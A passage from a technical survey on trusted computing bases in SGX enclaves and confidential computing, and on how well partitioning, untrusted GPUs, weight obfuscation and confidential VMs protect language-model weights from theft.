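One such image, for a service using the Flask web framework, was 1.3 GB, and the service read about 80 MB of it at startup. Teams tend to use the same base image for development, testing and production, and few later remove what production doesn't need.

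Machine-learning images are especially large. A TensorFlow image with GPU support was 2.67 GB compressed. Zhang and colleagues examined 15 images from 2020 to 2022 to find out how much of their contents a real job uses. They ran a training, tuning or serving task in each, recorded which files the program opened, and deleted the rest. Up to 80% of an image's size was unnecessary for its task. One reason is that a framework includes code for training models, such as the code that calculates gradients, which a server that only answers requests doesn't need.

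Their method works on whole files, so it counts a library as necessary even if the program opens it to use a single function. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, therefore looked inside the libraries. They examined more than 300 libraries from four frameworks under ten workloads and found a great deal of unused CPU and GPU code. Earlier tools for removing unused code had mostly ignored the GPU code.

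Source counts can mislead in the same way. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), a system for writing TEE software for small Arm chips in Haskell, has 4,548 lines of its own, and the standard-library modules that the compiler loads to build it add 13,258 more. The device receives less than the total of 17,806 lines because the compiler discards unused definitions before it generates code. The total is therefore a cautious upper limit, but it excludes the compiler and Haskell's runtime system, which the user must also trust.

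Which of these measures best describes a TCB depends on what an attacker can reach. A file in a container image that the program never opens is not in the enclave's memory, and Gramine won't open it unless the manifest lists it. Image sizes therefore exaggerate the TCB considerably. Counting only the code that ran during a test understates it, because attackers don't limit themselves to normal requests. Someone testing an OpenSSL server with ordinary web traffic in 2013 might never have sent a heartbeat message, and would then have counted the code behind Heartbleed as unused. A better measure is the code that the enclave has loaded or that a request can make it load, but few of the published figures use it.

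Removing unused code would turn the smaller figures into real reductions, but it is hard to tell which code is unused. Zhang and colleagues first tried an existing tool, DockerSlim, which broke the containers by deleting GPU libraries that the programs needed. The second tool they tried missed some files that more complex programs opened, and it worked only after they modified it. A trimmed image is also known to work only for the tasks that someone tested, so a rarely used feature or an unusual error may need code that was removed.

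## Whether more trusted code means more exploitable flaws

Counting lines of trusted code is useful only if more lines give attackers more ways in. Lind and colleagues think they do. But the two studies they cite to show that bugs increase in proportion to code date from 1985 and 2003 and cover bugs in general, many of which attackers can't exploit.

Tsai and colleagues disagree. They put the amount of trusted code in Graphene-SGX, SCONE and Panoply, excluding the C library, within one order of magnitude of each other, and they argue that differences of that size are a poor guide to risk. They cite *A Clairvoyant Approach to Evaluating Software (In)Security* (Jain, Tsai and Porter, 2017). Tsai and Porter also built Graphene-SGX, so the paper's data deserve a close look.

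### What 164 programs show

Jain and colleagues used the CVE database, a public catalogue of known security flaws. They chose 164 open-source programs whose oldest and newest entries were at least five years apart, counted the lines of code in each, and compared the counts with the number of reported vulnerabilities. The programs had 5,975 vulnerabilities between them, and 126 of the programs were mainly in C. The line that fits the data is:

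log10(vulnerabilities) = 0.17 + 0.39 × log10(kLoC)

An exponent of 0.39 means that reported vulnerabilities grow more slowly than code; proportional growth would give an exponent of 1. A program with ten times as much code has about 2.5 times as many reported vulnerabilities, and one with a hundred times as much has about six times as many. Running Memcached on Graphene puts about 17 times as much code in the enclave as Glamdring's split version does, which on this trend would mean about three times as many vulnerabilities.

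Individual programs often lie far from the line, as size accounts for only about 25% of the variation on logarithmic scales. Jain and colleagues suggest that the programmers' skill, the maturity of the code and the amount of review also matter. Cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths a program can take, did no better than line counts.

They conclude that line counts mean little when two programs differ by less than one or two orders of magnitude. This claim is stronger than the version Tsai and colleagues cite, and probably too strong. A quarter of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is very unlikely to arise by chance among 164 programs. So larger programs in the sample tend to have more reported flaws, but a customer can't use the data to determine which of two programs of similar size is safer.

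The sample also has biases with opposite effects on the trend. A program needed at least two reports, years apart, to be included. Small programs with no reported flaws are therefore missing, which makes small programs look worse than they are and flattens the trend. Large programs are often popular and attract more scrutiny, which would make the trend steeper. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that CVE data cover only software that people have used or studied enough to report on. New CVE reports rose from 1,020 in 2000 to 14,714 in 2017, according to an article from USENIX (2019). It is impossible to tell from those totals alone whether software got worse, there was more of it, or people looked harder for flaws.

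For enclaves, the study's biggest limitation is that it compares different programs by different teams. Partitioning takes a single program and moves some of its code out of the enclave, along with any flaws in that code. Jain and colleagues argue that developers can't easily judge whether a change improves security, but they make an exception for deleting large amounts of code. Their data are a fair objection to ranking Graphene-SGX, SCONE and Panoply by line count, but a much weaker objection to the case for Glamdring, which depends on removing code.

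Which code a developer removes also matters. Jain and colleagues describe earlier research that identified 80% of the vulnerable files in the Firefox browser and the Red Hat Linux kernel from basic properties such as length and number of branches. If flaws cluster like this, moving the right 10,000 lines out of an enclave could rid it of more flaws than moving out 50,000 others.

### Asking the host for less

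A library OS adds trusted code partly so that the enclave makes fewer requests to the host. For example, Linux programs use the system call *fcntl* to change the settings of an open file. Graphene-SGX handles the whole call inside the enclave, so the host cannot return a false result.

Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2019) designed SGX-LKL around this idea. They first decided what the host should be allowed to do, then put everything else in the enclave. This required a complete library OS based on the Linux kernel, with its own file system and network stack. The enclave and the host communicate through only seven calls. Two read and write disk blocks, two receive and send network packets, and the others wait for network events, report hardware exceptions and read the clock.

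Priebe and colleagues compared this interface with those of three earlier systems:

| System | Files, network and other input/output | Events | Time | Threads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-LKL | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Haven | 11 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| Graphene-SGX | 29 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Panoply | 239 | 22 | 12 | 29 | 302 |

Tsai and colleagues counted 28 calls for Graphene-SGX, and Panoply's designers counted 254 functions. Priebe and colleagues took their figures for these two systems from the published source code, which may explain why their figures differ from these. The systems rank in the same order by either set of counts, and that order is roughly the reverse of their order by amount of trusted code.

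The number of calls is only a rough guide to the danger, because some of the host's answers are much easier to check than others. Error codes and cryptographically protected blocks of data are easy to check, but file sizes are harder. If the host manages the file system, as it does for Graphene-SGX and Panoply, the enclave can check whether a reported size is plausible but not whether it is correct. SGX-LKL avoids file names, memory addresses and similar values altogether. Of the values it still receives, the time is the only one it can't check against a fixed list or range.

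Tsai and colleagues sorted their 28 calls by what a dishonest host could achieve:

- 18 are safe, because the enclave can easily check the answer.
- 6 are benign, because the library OS can reject a wrong answer or make up for it. If the host ignores a request to send data, for instance, later integrity checks reveal this.
- 2 are open to denial of service. A thread that waits for another thread, or for data to arrive, may wait forever.
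- 2 are unsafe, namely those that return file metadata and directory listings.

Under this scheme, a dishonest answer could mislead the application through only two calls, provided that the code performs every check correctly.

The calls an enclave makes can also reveal secrets. A host that sees which disk blocks a program reads may be able to infer what the program is doing. SGX-LKL therefore shuffles the blocks, adds dummy calls and keeps network traffic between trusted machines at a constant rate. In 2019 tests with all these protections on, training neural networks in TensorFlow on one machine had an overhead of 14–21%. The tests used emulated enclaves to avoid the memory limits of SGX at the time.

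A wide interface also takes more work to maintain. In *An Evaluation of Methods to Port Legacy Code to SGX Enclaves*, Shanker, Joseph and Ganapathy (2020) tracked ten versions of the C library glibc, which gained 129 functions, lost 23 and ended with 2,128. Over nine versions, the Linux kernel gained 12 system calls and ended with 345. A system that forwards C library functions to the host, as Panoply does, has to keep up with the interface that changes faster. The wrappers that pass a function's data across the boundary are handwritten, and each one has to handle a hostile host correctly. Shanker and colleagues had to write ten more wrappers to run the compression program bzip2 on Panoply. They wrote 30 more for Memcached and still couldn't get it to run.

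### Thirty-five flaws at the boundary

In 2019, Van Bulck and colleagues reviewed eight open-source frameworks by hand, looking only at the code that runs when control or data crosses the enclave boundary. Two were the library OSes Graphene-SGX and SGX-LKL. Four were development kits from Intel, Microsoft, Google and Fortanix, which programmers can use to write small enclaves or split existing programs. The other two, Keystone and Sancus, were research systems for other processors, and Sancus runs on a 16-bit microcontroller.

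They found 35 flaws, with at least one in every framework. The flaws fell into ten classes, including these:

- The entry code fails to reset processor settings that the host may have changed, which can corrupt the enclave's memory.
- The enclave accepts a memory address from the host without making sure that it lies outside the enclave, and may then reveal or overwrite its own secrets.
- A calculation with a length supplied by the host overflows, so a bad address passes the check.
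- The enclave checks a value in shared memory, but the host changes it before the enclave uses it.
- The compiler leaves unused gaps in a data record, and the enclave sends out old secrets that happen to be in them.

In one demonstration, the researchers recovered a complete encryption key from an enclave they had built with Intel's kit. The developers of the affected projects acknowledged the flaws, and Intel, Microsoft, Google and the Rust project released fixes.

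Fortanix's kit shows that a flaw can occur in very little code. Its designers used Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and deliberately kept the host interface very narrow. Every address from the host had to pass through a single data type that checked it, but the function that did the checking had a flaw, even though it was only a few lines long.

Fixing a flaw can also introduce a new one. Intel's kit leaked information about enclave memory through a side channel, and Van Bulck and colleagues recommended a fix. Microsoft seems to have adopted the same approach in its own kit, but it left out one step. Its version could corrupt memory, which is worse than the original leak.

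The library OSes and the development kits tended to have different weaknesses. A library OS has to check the results of many system calls, so Iago attacks are a bigger problem for it than for a kit with few built-in calls to the host. But a library OS has a fixed interface, so its developers can inspect every record that leaves the enclave for gaps containing secrets. Each programmer who uses a kit designs a new interface, so the kit's makers have to leave part of this inspection to programmers who may never have heard of the problem.

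Graphene-SGX had many of these flaws, including one in the code that accepts network connections. Tsai and colleagues had not classed any network calls as unsafe. They sorted calls by whether an enclave can check the answers, and the reviewers found places where the code checked them wrongly. SGX-LKL also did badly, and the version reviewed used calls outside the seven in the published design, such as one that obtains memory from the host.

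Van Bulck, Alder and Piessens (2022), in *A Case for Unified ABI Shielding in Intel SGX Runtimes*, examined an even smaller piece of code, the routine that runs each time a program enters or leaves an enclave. In the eight systems they compared, it was between 49 and 427 lines long. Earlier studies had tested some of these systems and found at least one flaw in each, and the longer routines were not consistently worse. The two shortest routines came from research prototypes, and one of them, SGX-LKL's, was so vulnerable that its developers replaced it with Microsoft's. Code can be short because it leaves out necessary checks, and judging it by line count would then make it look safer than it is.

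Projects also repeated each other's mistakes. Intel, Microsoft, Fortanix and Graphene all fixed the same oversight in October and November 2019. Enarx, which began in February 2020, made the same mistake and fixed it only in 2022. Van Bulck, Alder and Piessens want all SGX projects to share a single entry routine that experts can test thoroughly and eventually verify. They concede that a flaw in it would then affect every project.

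These reviews show that a small TCB can still be badly flawed, and that partitioning a program doesn't prevent this. But they can't show that a larger TCB adds no risk. The 2019 review assumed that the application inside the enclave had no memory errors, and it didn't examine the rest of the library OS or the C library. A large enclave has the same kinds of boundary flaws as a small one, plus any flaws in its additional code.

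### Which attackers can reach a flaw

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of attacker as one. One kind controls the host and can falsify its replies to the enclave, interrupt the enclave at any moment and change the memory outside it. Against this attacker, the number of places where host data enters the enclave matters more than the total number of lines of code. Adding code can improve security, for example when a library OS handles a call that would otherwise go to the host.

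A remote client can do none of this, but it can send the application any request. The amount of code matters more directly for this attacker, because every parser, protocol library and application function that handles requests could contain a flaw the client can exploit. A narrow host interface does not prevent such attacks. If a server with the Heartbleed bug ran on SGX-LKL, the leaked memory would leave the enclave through the ordinary call for sending network packets.

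Moving operating system code into the enclave can therefore improve protection against the host while weakening it against clients. With Graphene-SGX, the host's network stack processes incoming packets. An attacker who exploits a flaw there gains control of the host, which the enclave already distrusts. SGX-LKL runs its own network stack inside the enclave, where the same flaw would put the enclave's secrets at risk. Its encrypted private network limits who can exchange data with the application, but requiring every visitor to join one is impractical for a public web server.

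Each of the two main bodies of evidence covers one of these attackers and almost entirely leaves out the other. People who report ordinary software vulnerabilities generally assume that the operating system is not malicious. If a program fails only when the kernel gives it false information, they wouldn't normally count that as a vulnerability. The data from Jain and colleagues are thus mostly about flaws that an attacker can reach through ordinary input. The 35 flaws from the 2019 review are about attacks by a hostile host from outside the enclave boundary.

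A library OS adds only about 2% to the trusted code of a large model server built on PyTorch, so it probably makes little difference to a client looking for a flaw. It matters more against the host, where it and its shield provide most of the defence, and a mistake in a few lines of either can expose everything. Whoever runs the host can usually send requests too, so an enclave meant to keep out the cloud provider has to withstand both kinds of attack.

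### Cheaper searches and cheaper proofs

The CVE reports in the 2017 study cover only flaws that people had found by that April. Large code bases have always been partly protected because nobody had time to read all of them, and AI is removing that protection. SymTEE, for example, uses a language model to find missing input checks at enclave boundaries for a few cents per analysis. Searching all of PyTorch is a much bigger job than these small, well-defined cases. But as searching gets cheaper, the number of flaws that exist starts to matter more than the number reported. If large programs have had fewer reports per line partly because reviewers couldn't cover them, risk may come to follow size, as Lind and colleagues assumed, more closely than the 0.39 suggests.

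The owner of an enclave can run the same search before an attacker does. In 2014, few customers could inspect everything in a large enclave, but doing so is more realistic when software does most of the reading. The owner still has to find and fix every serious flaw that a client can reach, because an attacker needs only one.

Fixing a flaw in an enclave also takes more than changing the source code, because a dishonest host can keep running the vulnerable version until clients stop accepting its measurement. Automatic repair speeds up only part of this process, since maintainers still have to accept each fix and clients have to learn the new measurement.

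Formal verification could end the cycle of finding and patching flaws in some of the code. In 2017, Jain and colleagues argued that most software would remain unverified for a long time because few people could use the tools and someone had to write a specification that ruled out every attack. AI systems that write proofs can remove much of the first obstacle, but how hard the specification is to write depends on the program. SGX-LKL's call for reading the disk is fairly easy to specify, since it should return whatever the enclave last wrote to the requested block. Specifying that a model server never leaks its weights is much harder, because every legitimate answer depends on the weights.

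AI can also help rewrite old C code in languages such as Rust, which should prevent errors like the missing bounds check behind Heartbleed. Rewriting won't make the boundary safe by itself because some code still has to handle raw addresses from the host, as the flaw in Fortanix's kit showed. In the 2017 study, programs in Python had no fewer reported vulnerabilities than those in C or C++, although only six programs were in Python.

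AI tools probably favour small trusted code. A team could use them to verify or rewrite an entry routine of a few hundred lines, and perhaps a whole shield, which would rule out entire classes of flaw. For millions of lines of application code, they speed up both attacks and repairs. A service may end up safer than it is today if its owner constantly searches for flaws and patches them, but one that is moved into an enclave and then left alone will almost certainly become easier to attack.

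## Whether a model server can be partitioned

Partitioning worked well for LibreSSL, where little of the code used the signing key, and poorly for Memcached, which mostly stores and retrieves secrets. A language-model server is more like Memcached. The server's web-facing code never needs the weights and can stay outside the enclave, but the code that needs them performs nearly all the computation.

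### Following the weights through the server

The network front end receives a user's request, and the tokenizer turns its text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The scheduler decides which requests to run together. By then the weight loader has read the weights from disk, decrypted them and placed them in memory. The matrix kernels, which do the arithmetic, combine the tokens with the weights layer by layer and store some intermediate results in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the sampler uses the scores to pick one. That token becomes part of the input for the next step, and this repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

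If the weights are marked as secret and traced forward, as Glamdring does, the loader and the kernels are sensitive because they handle the weights directly. Everything the kernels produce derives from the weights, so the cache, the scores and the chosen token are sensitive too. The scheduler checks whether that token ends the reply, and the front end sends it to the user, so both also handle sensitive data. Under a strict reading, only the code that parses and tokenizes the incoming request can stay outside the enclave.

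Encryption stopped this spread in Memcached because the client who received the reply was entitled to the secret. A model server's client is not entitled to the weights but must receive outputs computed from them. The designer therefore has to choose the point at which outputs can be released, and the dataflow analysis can't determine where that should be.

The natural place to release output is just after the sampler. Releasing the full scores would reveal more, since the last layer computes perhaps 100,000 scores from a few thousand internal numbers using a fixed matrix. A client who collected enough complete score lists could work out much of that matrix's structure. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) put the boundary in a similar place for image classifiers on phones. They assume that an app shows only the predicted label and keeps the model's confidence inside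 the TEE, as all 24 Android apps they checked did. They don't try to stop attackers from learning from the released labels. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for language models, likewise doesn't try to stop users from deducing the parameters from many prompts and replies.

With the release point after the sampler, the server divides as follows:

| Component | Inside, to protect the weights | Inside, to protect prompts as well |
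|---|---|---|
| Network front end | No | Yes |
| Tokenizer | No | Yes |
| Scheduler | No, if the kernels check its instructions | Yes, if it handles the tokens |
| Weight loader | Yes | Yes |
| Matrix kernels | Yes | Yes |
| Cache | Yes | Yes |
| Sampler | Yes | Yes |

In vLLM, the cache is divided into numbered blocks, and the kernels receive a list of the blocks to use. An attacker who controlled a scheduler outside the enclave could supply a number beyond the end of the cache and perhaps make a kernel read other memory, including weights, so the kernels would have to check every block number. Otherwise the boundary is unusually simple, because the main data crossing it are lists of tokens, and each token must be a whole number smaller than the vocabulary size.

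Protecting prompts from the host removes most of the benefit of partitioning, because the user's encrypted connection then has to end inside the enclave. That brings in the web server and the tokenizer with all their libraries.

Designs that protect only the prompts can divide the work in almost the opposite way to the table. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) runs the weight multiplications on the cloud's ordinary GPU and puts normalisation, attention scores and sampling in a confidential VM. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) puts only the first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, in an SGX enclave on the user's machine. Neither design hides the weights outside the TEE from whoever runs the GPUs, so describing a model as "partly inside a TEE" is of little use without saying whose secret the TEE protects.

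### Seventy gigabytes for each step

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 70 GB for its weights. That is over 500 times the 128 MB of protected memory on early SGX chips. Even VGG16, an image classifier of about 550 MB, was too big to fit in that memory. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that when VGG16 ran entirely in an enclave, constantly swapping data in and out of protected memory slowed it severely.

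Swapping would be impractical for a large language model. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, reads nearly all 70 GB at each decoding step, when it produces the next token for each request in the batch, so no small subset of the weights accounts for most of the reads. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that PyTorch and vLLM keep the weights permanently in large, continuous regions of GPU memory and read them repeatedly in a predictable order. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but the choice depends on the token, so the server must keep all of them available.

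Later SGX chips have room for such a model, so the remaining problem is speed. A server processor that reads memory at 300 GB a second needs almost a quarter of a second to read 70 GB, which limits a single user to about four tokens a second. An H100 GPU reads its own memory about ten times as fast.

The designer must therefore either trust the GPU or hide the weights from it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trusts the GPU and proves facts about how someone trained or ran a model. The paper argues that language-model operations would be too slow inside one SGX enclave, so the system uses a TDX virtual machine with an H100. The GPU measures its own start-up code and firmware, and the customer has to trust both.

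*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the protected virtual machine loads the GPU driver into its own memory and uses it to send commands to the GPU. The design trusts only the processor and GPU packages, including the memory inside the GPU package, so all traffic between packages must be encrypted. This protects the weights at close to normal GPU speed, but it adds the driver, the firmware and the GPU to the TCB.

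Encryption slows training considerably when several GPUs exchange data constantly. With four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to about three times. These results are a poor guide to how much a model server would slow down, because it exchanges intermediate results instead of training updates. However, a server that spreads one model over several GPUs also has to secure each message.

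### Slalom and the untrusted GPU

Slalom uses an ordinary GPU without trusting it. The enclave runs the non-linear steps, which are about 1.5% of VGG16's computation, and sends every matrix multiplication to the GPU. The enclave must also hide the user's data from the GPU and check the results.

Slalom checks the GPU's answers with a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns *y* as the product of the input *x* and the weight matrix *W*. The enclave has already generated a secret random vector *s* and calculated *Ws*. It then compares *y·s* with *x·(Ws)*, which must be equal if the answer is right. This takes one multiplication for each number in the input and output, far fewer than the matrix multiplication takes. A wrong answer could pass by chance, but with Slalom's settings the probability over a 50-layer network is below one in 22 billion.

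To hide the input *x*, the enclave adds a random vector *r* and sends *x + r* to the GPU. The GPU returns *(x + r)W*, and the enclave subtracts *rW*, which it calculated before the request arrived, to get *xW*. The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime, so the masked input looks random to the GPU. The enclave must use each *r* only once.

With checking alone, VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times as fast as it did entirely in the enclave. With hidden inputs as well, the speedup was 10.7 times for VGG16 but only 4.1 times for one version of MobileNet, a network that does much less arithmetic in each layer. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. These measurements are from 2018 hardware, with SGX running a single thread.

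Slalom protects the user's input and the correctness of the result, but the GPU receives the weights *W* unencrypted. Tramèr and Boneh say they don't try to hide the weights from it. Their design suits a company that runs its own model for customers who want privacy or proof of correct answers, but it doesn't protect a company's weights from the owner of a rented GPU.

Hiding inputs also requires calculating *rW* for every layer and every request. Doing this work in advance helps if requests come in bursts, but a busy server has no quiet period in which to do it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in later designs that depend on such precomputation.

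Language models add another difficulty. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 66% of a transformer's computation is multiplying inputs by weights, and about 25% is multiplying attention matrices by each other. Both matrices in the second kind of multiplication depend on the user's text, so the enclave can't prepare the correction in advance as it does in Slalom.

### Keeping some of the weights inside

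Other researchers wanted to protect the weights from the owner of a phone or computer. They put the parts of a network that seemed most revealing in the TEE and left the rest on the GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested five such methods by trying to steal the models.

Their attacker starts with a public model of the same or an equivalent design, copies in whatever weights the GPU exposes, and trains the result on a few answers from the protected model. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the original training set. *TEESlice* (2024), a longer version of the study, covers five image classifiers and four data sets. It compares the accuracy of the stolen copies with what an attacker achieves when the whole model is in the TEE:

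| What stays in the TEE | Relative accuracy of the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.57 |
| The last layer | 4.27 |
| The first four layers | 4.10 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 3.85 |
| A random 20% of layers, with the other layers rescaled | 4.20 |
| Non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | 4.56 |
| Private slices and non-linear steps (TEESlice) | 1.32 |
| Everything | 1.00 |

The first five methods barely helped. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy was 81.6% with no protection, 79.3% with a fifth of the layers hidden, and 15.4% with everything hidden.

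Hiding more of the model helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much is enough. For the four methods that let the developer adjust the amount, reducing theft to the level of a fully hidden model required hiding between 82% and 95% of the computation on average. Some combinations of model and data required hiding only about 40%, while many others required hiding all of it. This is because training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so any exposed part reveals some of what the model learned.

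TEESlice, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose instead, divides the model before training. It adds small private "slices" between the layers of a public model and trains only the slices on the private data, leaving the public weights unchanged. The training program then removes the least useful slices while accuracy stays within about 1% of the original. The TEE runs the slices and the non-linear steps. The GPU runs the public layers, so the weights exposed there are already public. Slalom's methods hide the inputs from the GPU and check its answers.

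On average, only about 5% of the computation stayed inside the enclave, and throughput was 18 times that of running the whole model in SGX. Part of that average gain probably came from switching to a lighter network, because TEESlice used ResNet18 as the public model in every test, even when the original was the much heavier VGG16. Throughput rose by a factor of 27 to 47 for VGG16, but only about 6 to 8.5 for ResNet18 itself. The unprotected GPU was still more than four times as fast as TEESlice on ResNet18.

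Zhang and colleagues suggest using the same approach for language models by keeping LoRA adapters in the TEE. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that adapt an existing model to a new task, and they can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that keeping every adapter in the TEE causes too much communication with the rest of the machine, so they protect only the most sensitive ones. This is faster but brings back the problem of judging which weights are sensitive. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan and Zhang (2025) keep more of a LLaMA-2 model in SGX, including the feed-forward transformations as well as the adapters, and encrypt the multiplications they send to the GPU.

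TEESlice is convincing for a company that wants to protect what it added by fine-tuning an open model. It doesn't help companies that train their own models from scratch, because those models have no public part to put on the GPU. These companies own most of the weights worth a serious attempt at theft.

### Disguising the weights

The remaining way to use an untrusted GPU is to give it altered weights and correct the results in the TEE. The obvious version, adapted from Slalom's mask for inputs, adds a random matrix *R* to the weights *W*. For an input *x*, the GPU returns *x(W + R)* and the TEE subtracts *xR*. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that this hides the weights well but saves the TEE no work, because calculating *xR* takes as much work as calculating *xW*. Slalom could calculate its correction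 in advance because the weights were fixed, but *xR* depends on the user's input, which arrives only with the request.

A disguise is therefore useful only if the TEE can undo it with little computation. Multiplying a weight matrix with *n* rows and columns by an input of *l* tokens takes about *n²l* steps, and Wang and colleagues look for corrections that take about *nl*. When *n* is 1,024, such a correction takes roughly a thousandth as many steps as the multiplication. Most published schemes stay within this limit by shuffling the columns of the matrix or multiplying them by secret numbers.

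Each column is a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction. Shuffling and scaling the columns changes their positions and lengths but not their directions. Fine-tuning a public model hardly changes the directions either, so an attacker can match each disguised column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction. Wang and colleagues did this and then adjusted the lengths with a little training. Their stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as those from an attack without the exposed weights, compared with 1.70 times when the weights had no disguise.

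They proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret arrow to each column. It had 2.83 times lower latency than running the whole model in SGX, and they argued that breaking it would mean solving a hard problem in cryptography. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that this argument had the implication backwards, and they also broke the scheme. Because every column contains a multiple of the same secret arrow, an attacker can estimate the arrow's direction from the whole matrix and remove it. The classifiers they rebuilt, without querying the protected model, gave the same answers as the originals on 94–99.5% of test inputs.

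Using more secret arrows weakened the attack. With 512, agreement on one task fell to 48%, but the attacker could still match almost every column. Each extra arrow also adds to what the TEE must correct.

Zhou and colleagues showed that the problem was wider. They reduced the core of seven published schemes to four operations, and proved that any computationally practical combination of these has the form *(W + S + L)DΠ*. *S* changes a few individual weights in *W*, *L* adds a mask built from a few directions, *D* scales the columns and *Π* shuffles them. When the TEE changes its keys, it produces a differently disguised copy of the same weights, and their attack compares several of these copies. The stolen models were 1.45 times as accurate as those from an attack without the disguised weights, compared with 1.46 times when the weights had no protection.

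One of the schemes they broke comes from *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which had reported latency 1.49 times that of unprotected inference, compared with 112 times when the whole model runs in a TEE. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes a general pattern in which schemes are either slow or insecure, and proposes one intended to be both fast and secure.

Zhou and colleagues propose a replacement that mixes both rows and columns. It resisted their attack, but they didn't adapt the attack to it and don't claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak was broken quickly, so it would be unwise to rely on the new scheme yet. The prototype was also slow. One block of BERT, a small language model from 2018, took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's arithmetic took about 5. Moving data and applying or undoing the disguise took the rest. The prototype used Python and ordinary sockets,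 so a careful implementation would be much faster, but the TEE and the connection to it would probably remain the bottleneck.

These attacks all use the public model from which the owner started. A model trained privately from scratch has no public starting point, so it might be harder to recover. But the largest language model that Zhou and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters and was derived from a public model, so their results don't show whether a large private model would be safe. For such a model in a data centre, a confidential GPU is the better choice. Disguised weights are mainly of interest for phones and other devices without one.

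### A small, fixed engine

PyTorch doesn't have to be inside the enclave, even if all the weights do. A transformer needs only a few kinds of operation, mainly matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and sampling. An engine written for a single model could leave out Python, plug-ins, training code and support for other file formats.

In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh wrote a small C++ library for SGX because TensorFlow was hard to move into it. They built the library on Eigen, the linear algebra package that TensorFlow used on CPUs. Outside the enclave, it was about as fast as TensorFlow on a CPU, but it supported only the layers that their image classifiers needed.

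Building such an engine for a large language model would have three main costs:

- **Model coverage.** New models often change the attention method or the number format, and each change needs new code.
- **Speed.** Much of a modern server's throughput comes from tuned GPU kernels and careful scheduling of many requests, which a simple engine would lack.
- **Updates.** vLLM's users get improvements from a large community. The owner of a private engine has to write and check each one, then give clients a new measurement to accept.

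The first drawback may be tolerable for a company that serves a few models of its own design. AI coding tools also make new kernels easier to write, though someone still has to check them. Speed is harder to give up, because if each GPU handles half as many requests, the company needs twice as many GPUs to serve the same traffic.

A small engine would also leave much of the TCB in place. On a confidential GPU, it could replace PyTorch, Python and most of vLLM, but it would still need NVIDIA's driver and firmware and, normally, a Linux guest. But the code it removed would be some of the easiest for a client to reach. If the front end and tokenizer ran in a separate protected process or virtual machine, the engine would receive only lists of token numbers and a few settings. A flaw in the web server would then expose users' prompts but not, by itself, the weights.

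Nobody appears to have published a minimal, single-model engine for a large language model on a confidential data-centre GPU. The closest published systems run on small devices. *ASGARD* brings an Arm chip's built-in accelerator into a protected virtual machine, strips unneeded code from both the platform and the application, and reports almost no slowdown, but it protects on-device neural networks rather than large models on servers. *TZ-LLM* has to balance fast replies against the memory that stored weights take from everything else. It uses llama.cpp, which supports many models, so its engine is not specialised to one.

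## What whole-stack enclaves do and do not protect for model weights

No one has published a small engine for large models, so a company that wants its weights in a TEE has to include the usual software. In practice, it runs Linux, NVIDIA's driver, PyTorch and an inference server such as vLLM in a confidential VM connected to a confidential GPU. How well this protects the weights depends on who is trying to steal them.

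Most published systems of this kind aim to protect users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats protecting data (prompts and replies) and protecting the model as independent goals that need separate designs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, argues that a system built for the first goal also serves the second, because a thief would have to break the same protections to get the weights. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who controls only the host. But a server handles a small share of users' prompts at any time and often holds a complete copy of the model, so a single break-in harms the model's owner much more than it harms the average user.

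### Cloud administrators and malware on the host

A cloud administrator can ordinarily copy a customer's disks, snapshot the memory of its machines and restart them. With a confidential VM, the administrator gets only encrypted memory and encrypted weight files. Malware that has taken over the host also gets only encrypted data, because the hardware treats everything outside the VM the same way.

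The owner still has to get the decryption key into the VM. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key management service (KMS) sends it through the attestation exchange described earlier, encrypted to a temporary public key that the protected program generated.

Attacking the KMS may be easier than attacking the VM. If the owner uses the cloud provider's KMS, an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the KMS policy to allow decryption, and take the model without touching the TEE. The owner can run a KMS on its own machines instead, but must then build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. A third option is to put the KMS inside the TEE so that the key never leaves, but some confidential VMs have no persistent storage for the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline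 except when a server needs to load the weights.

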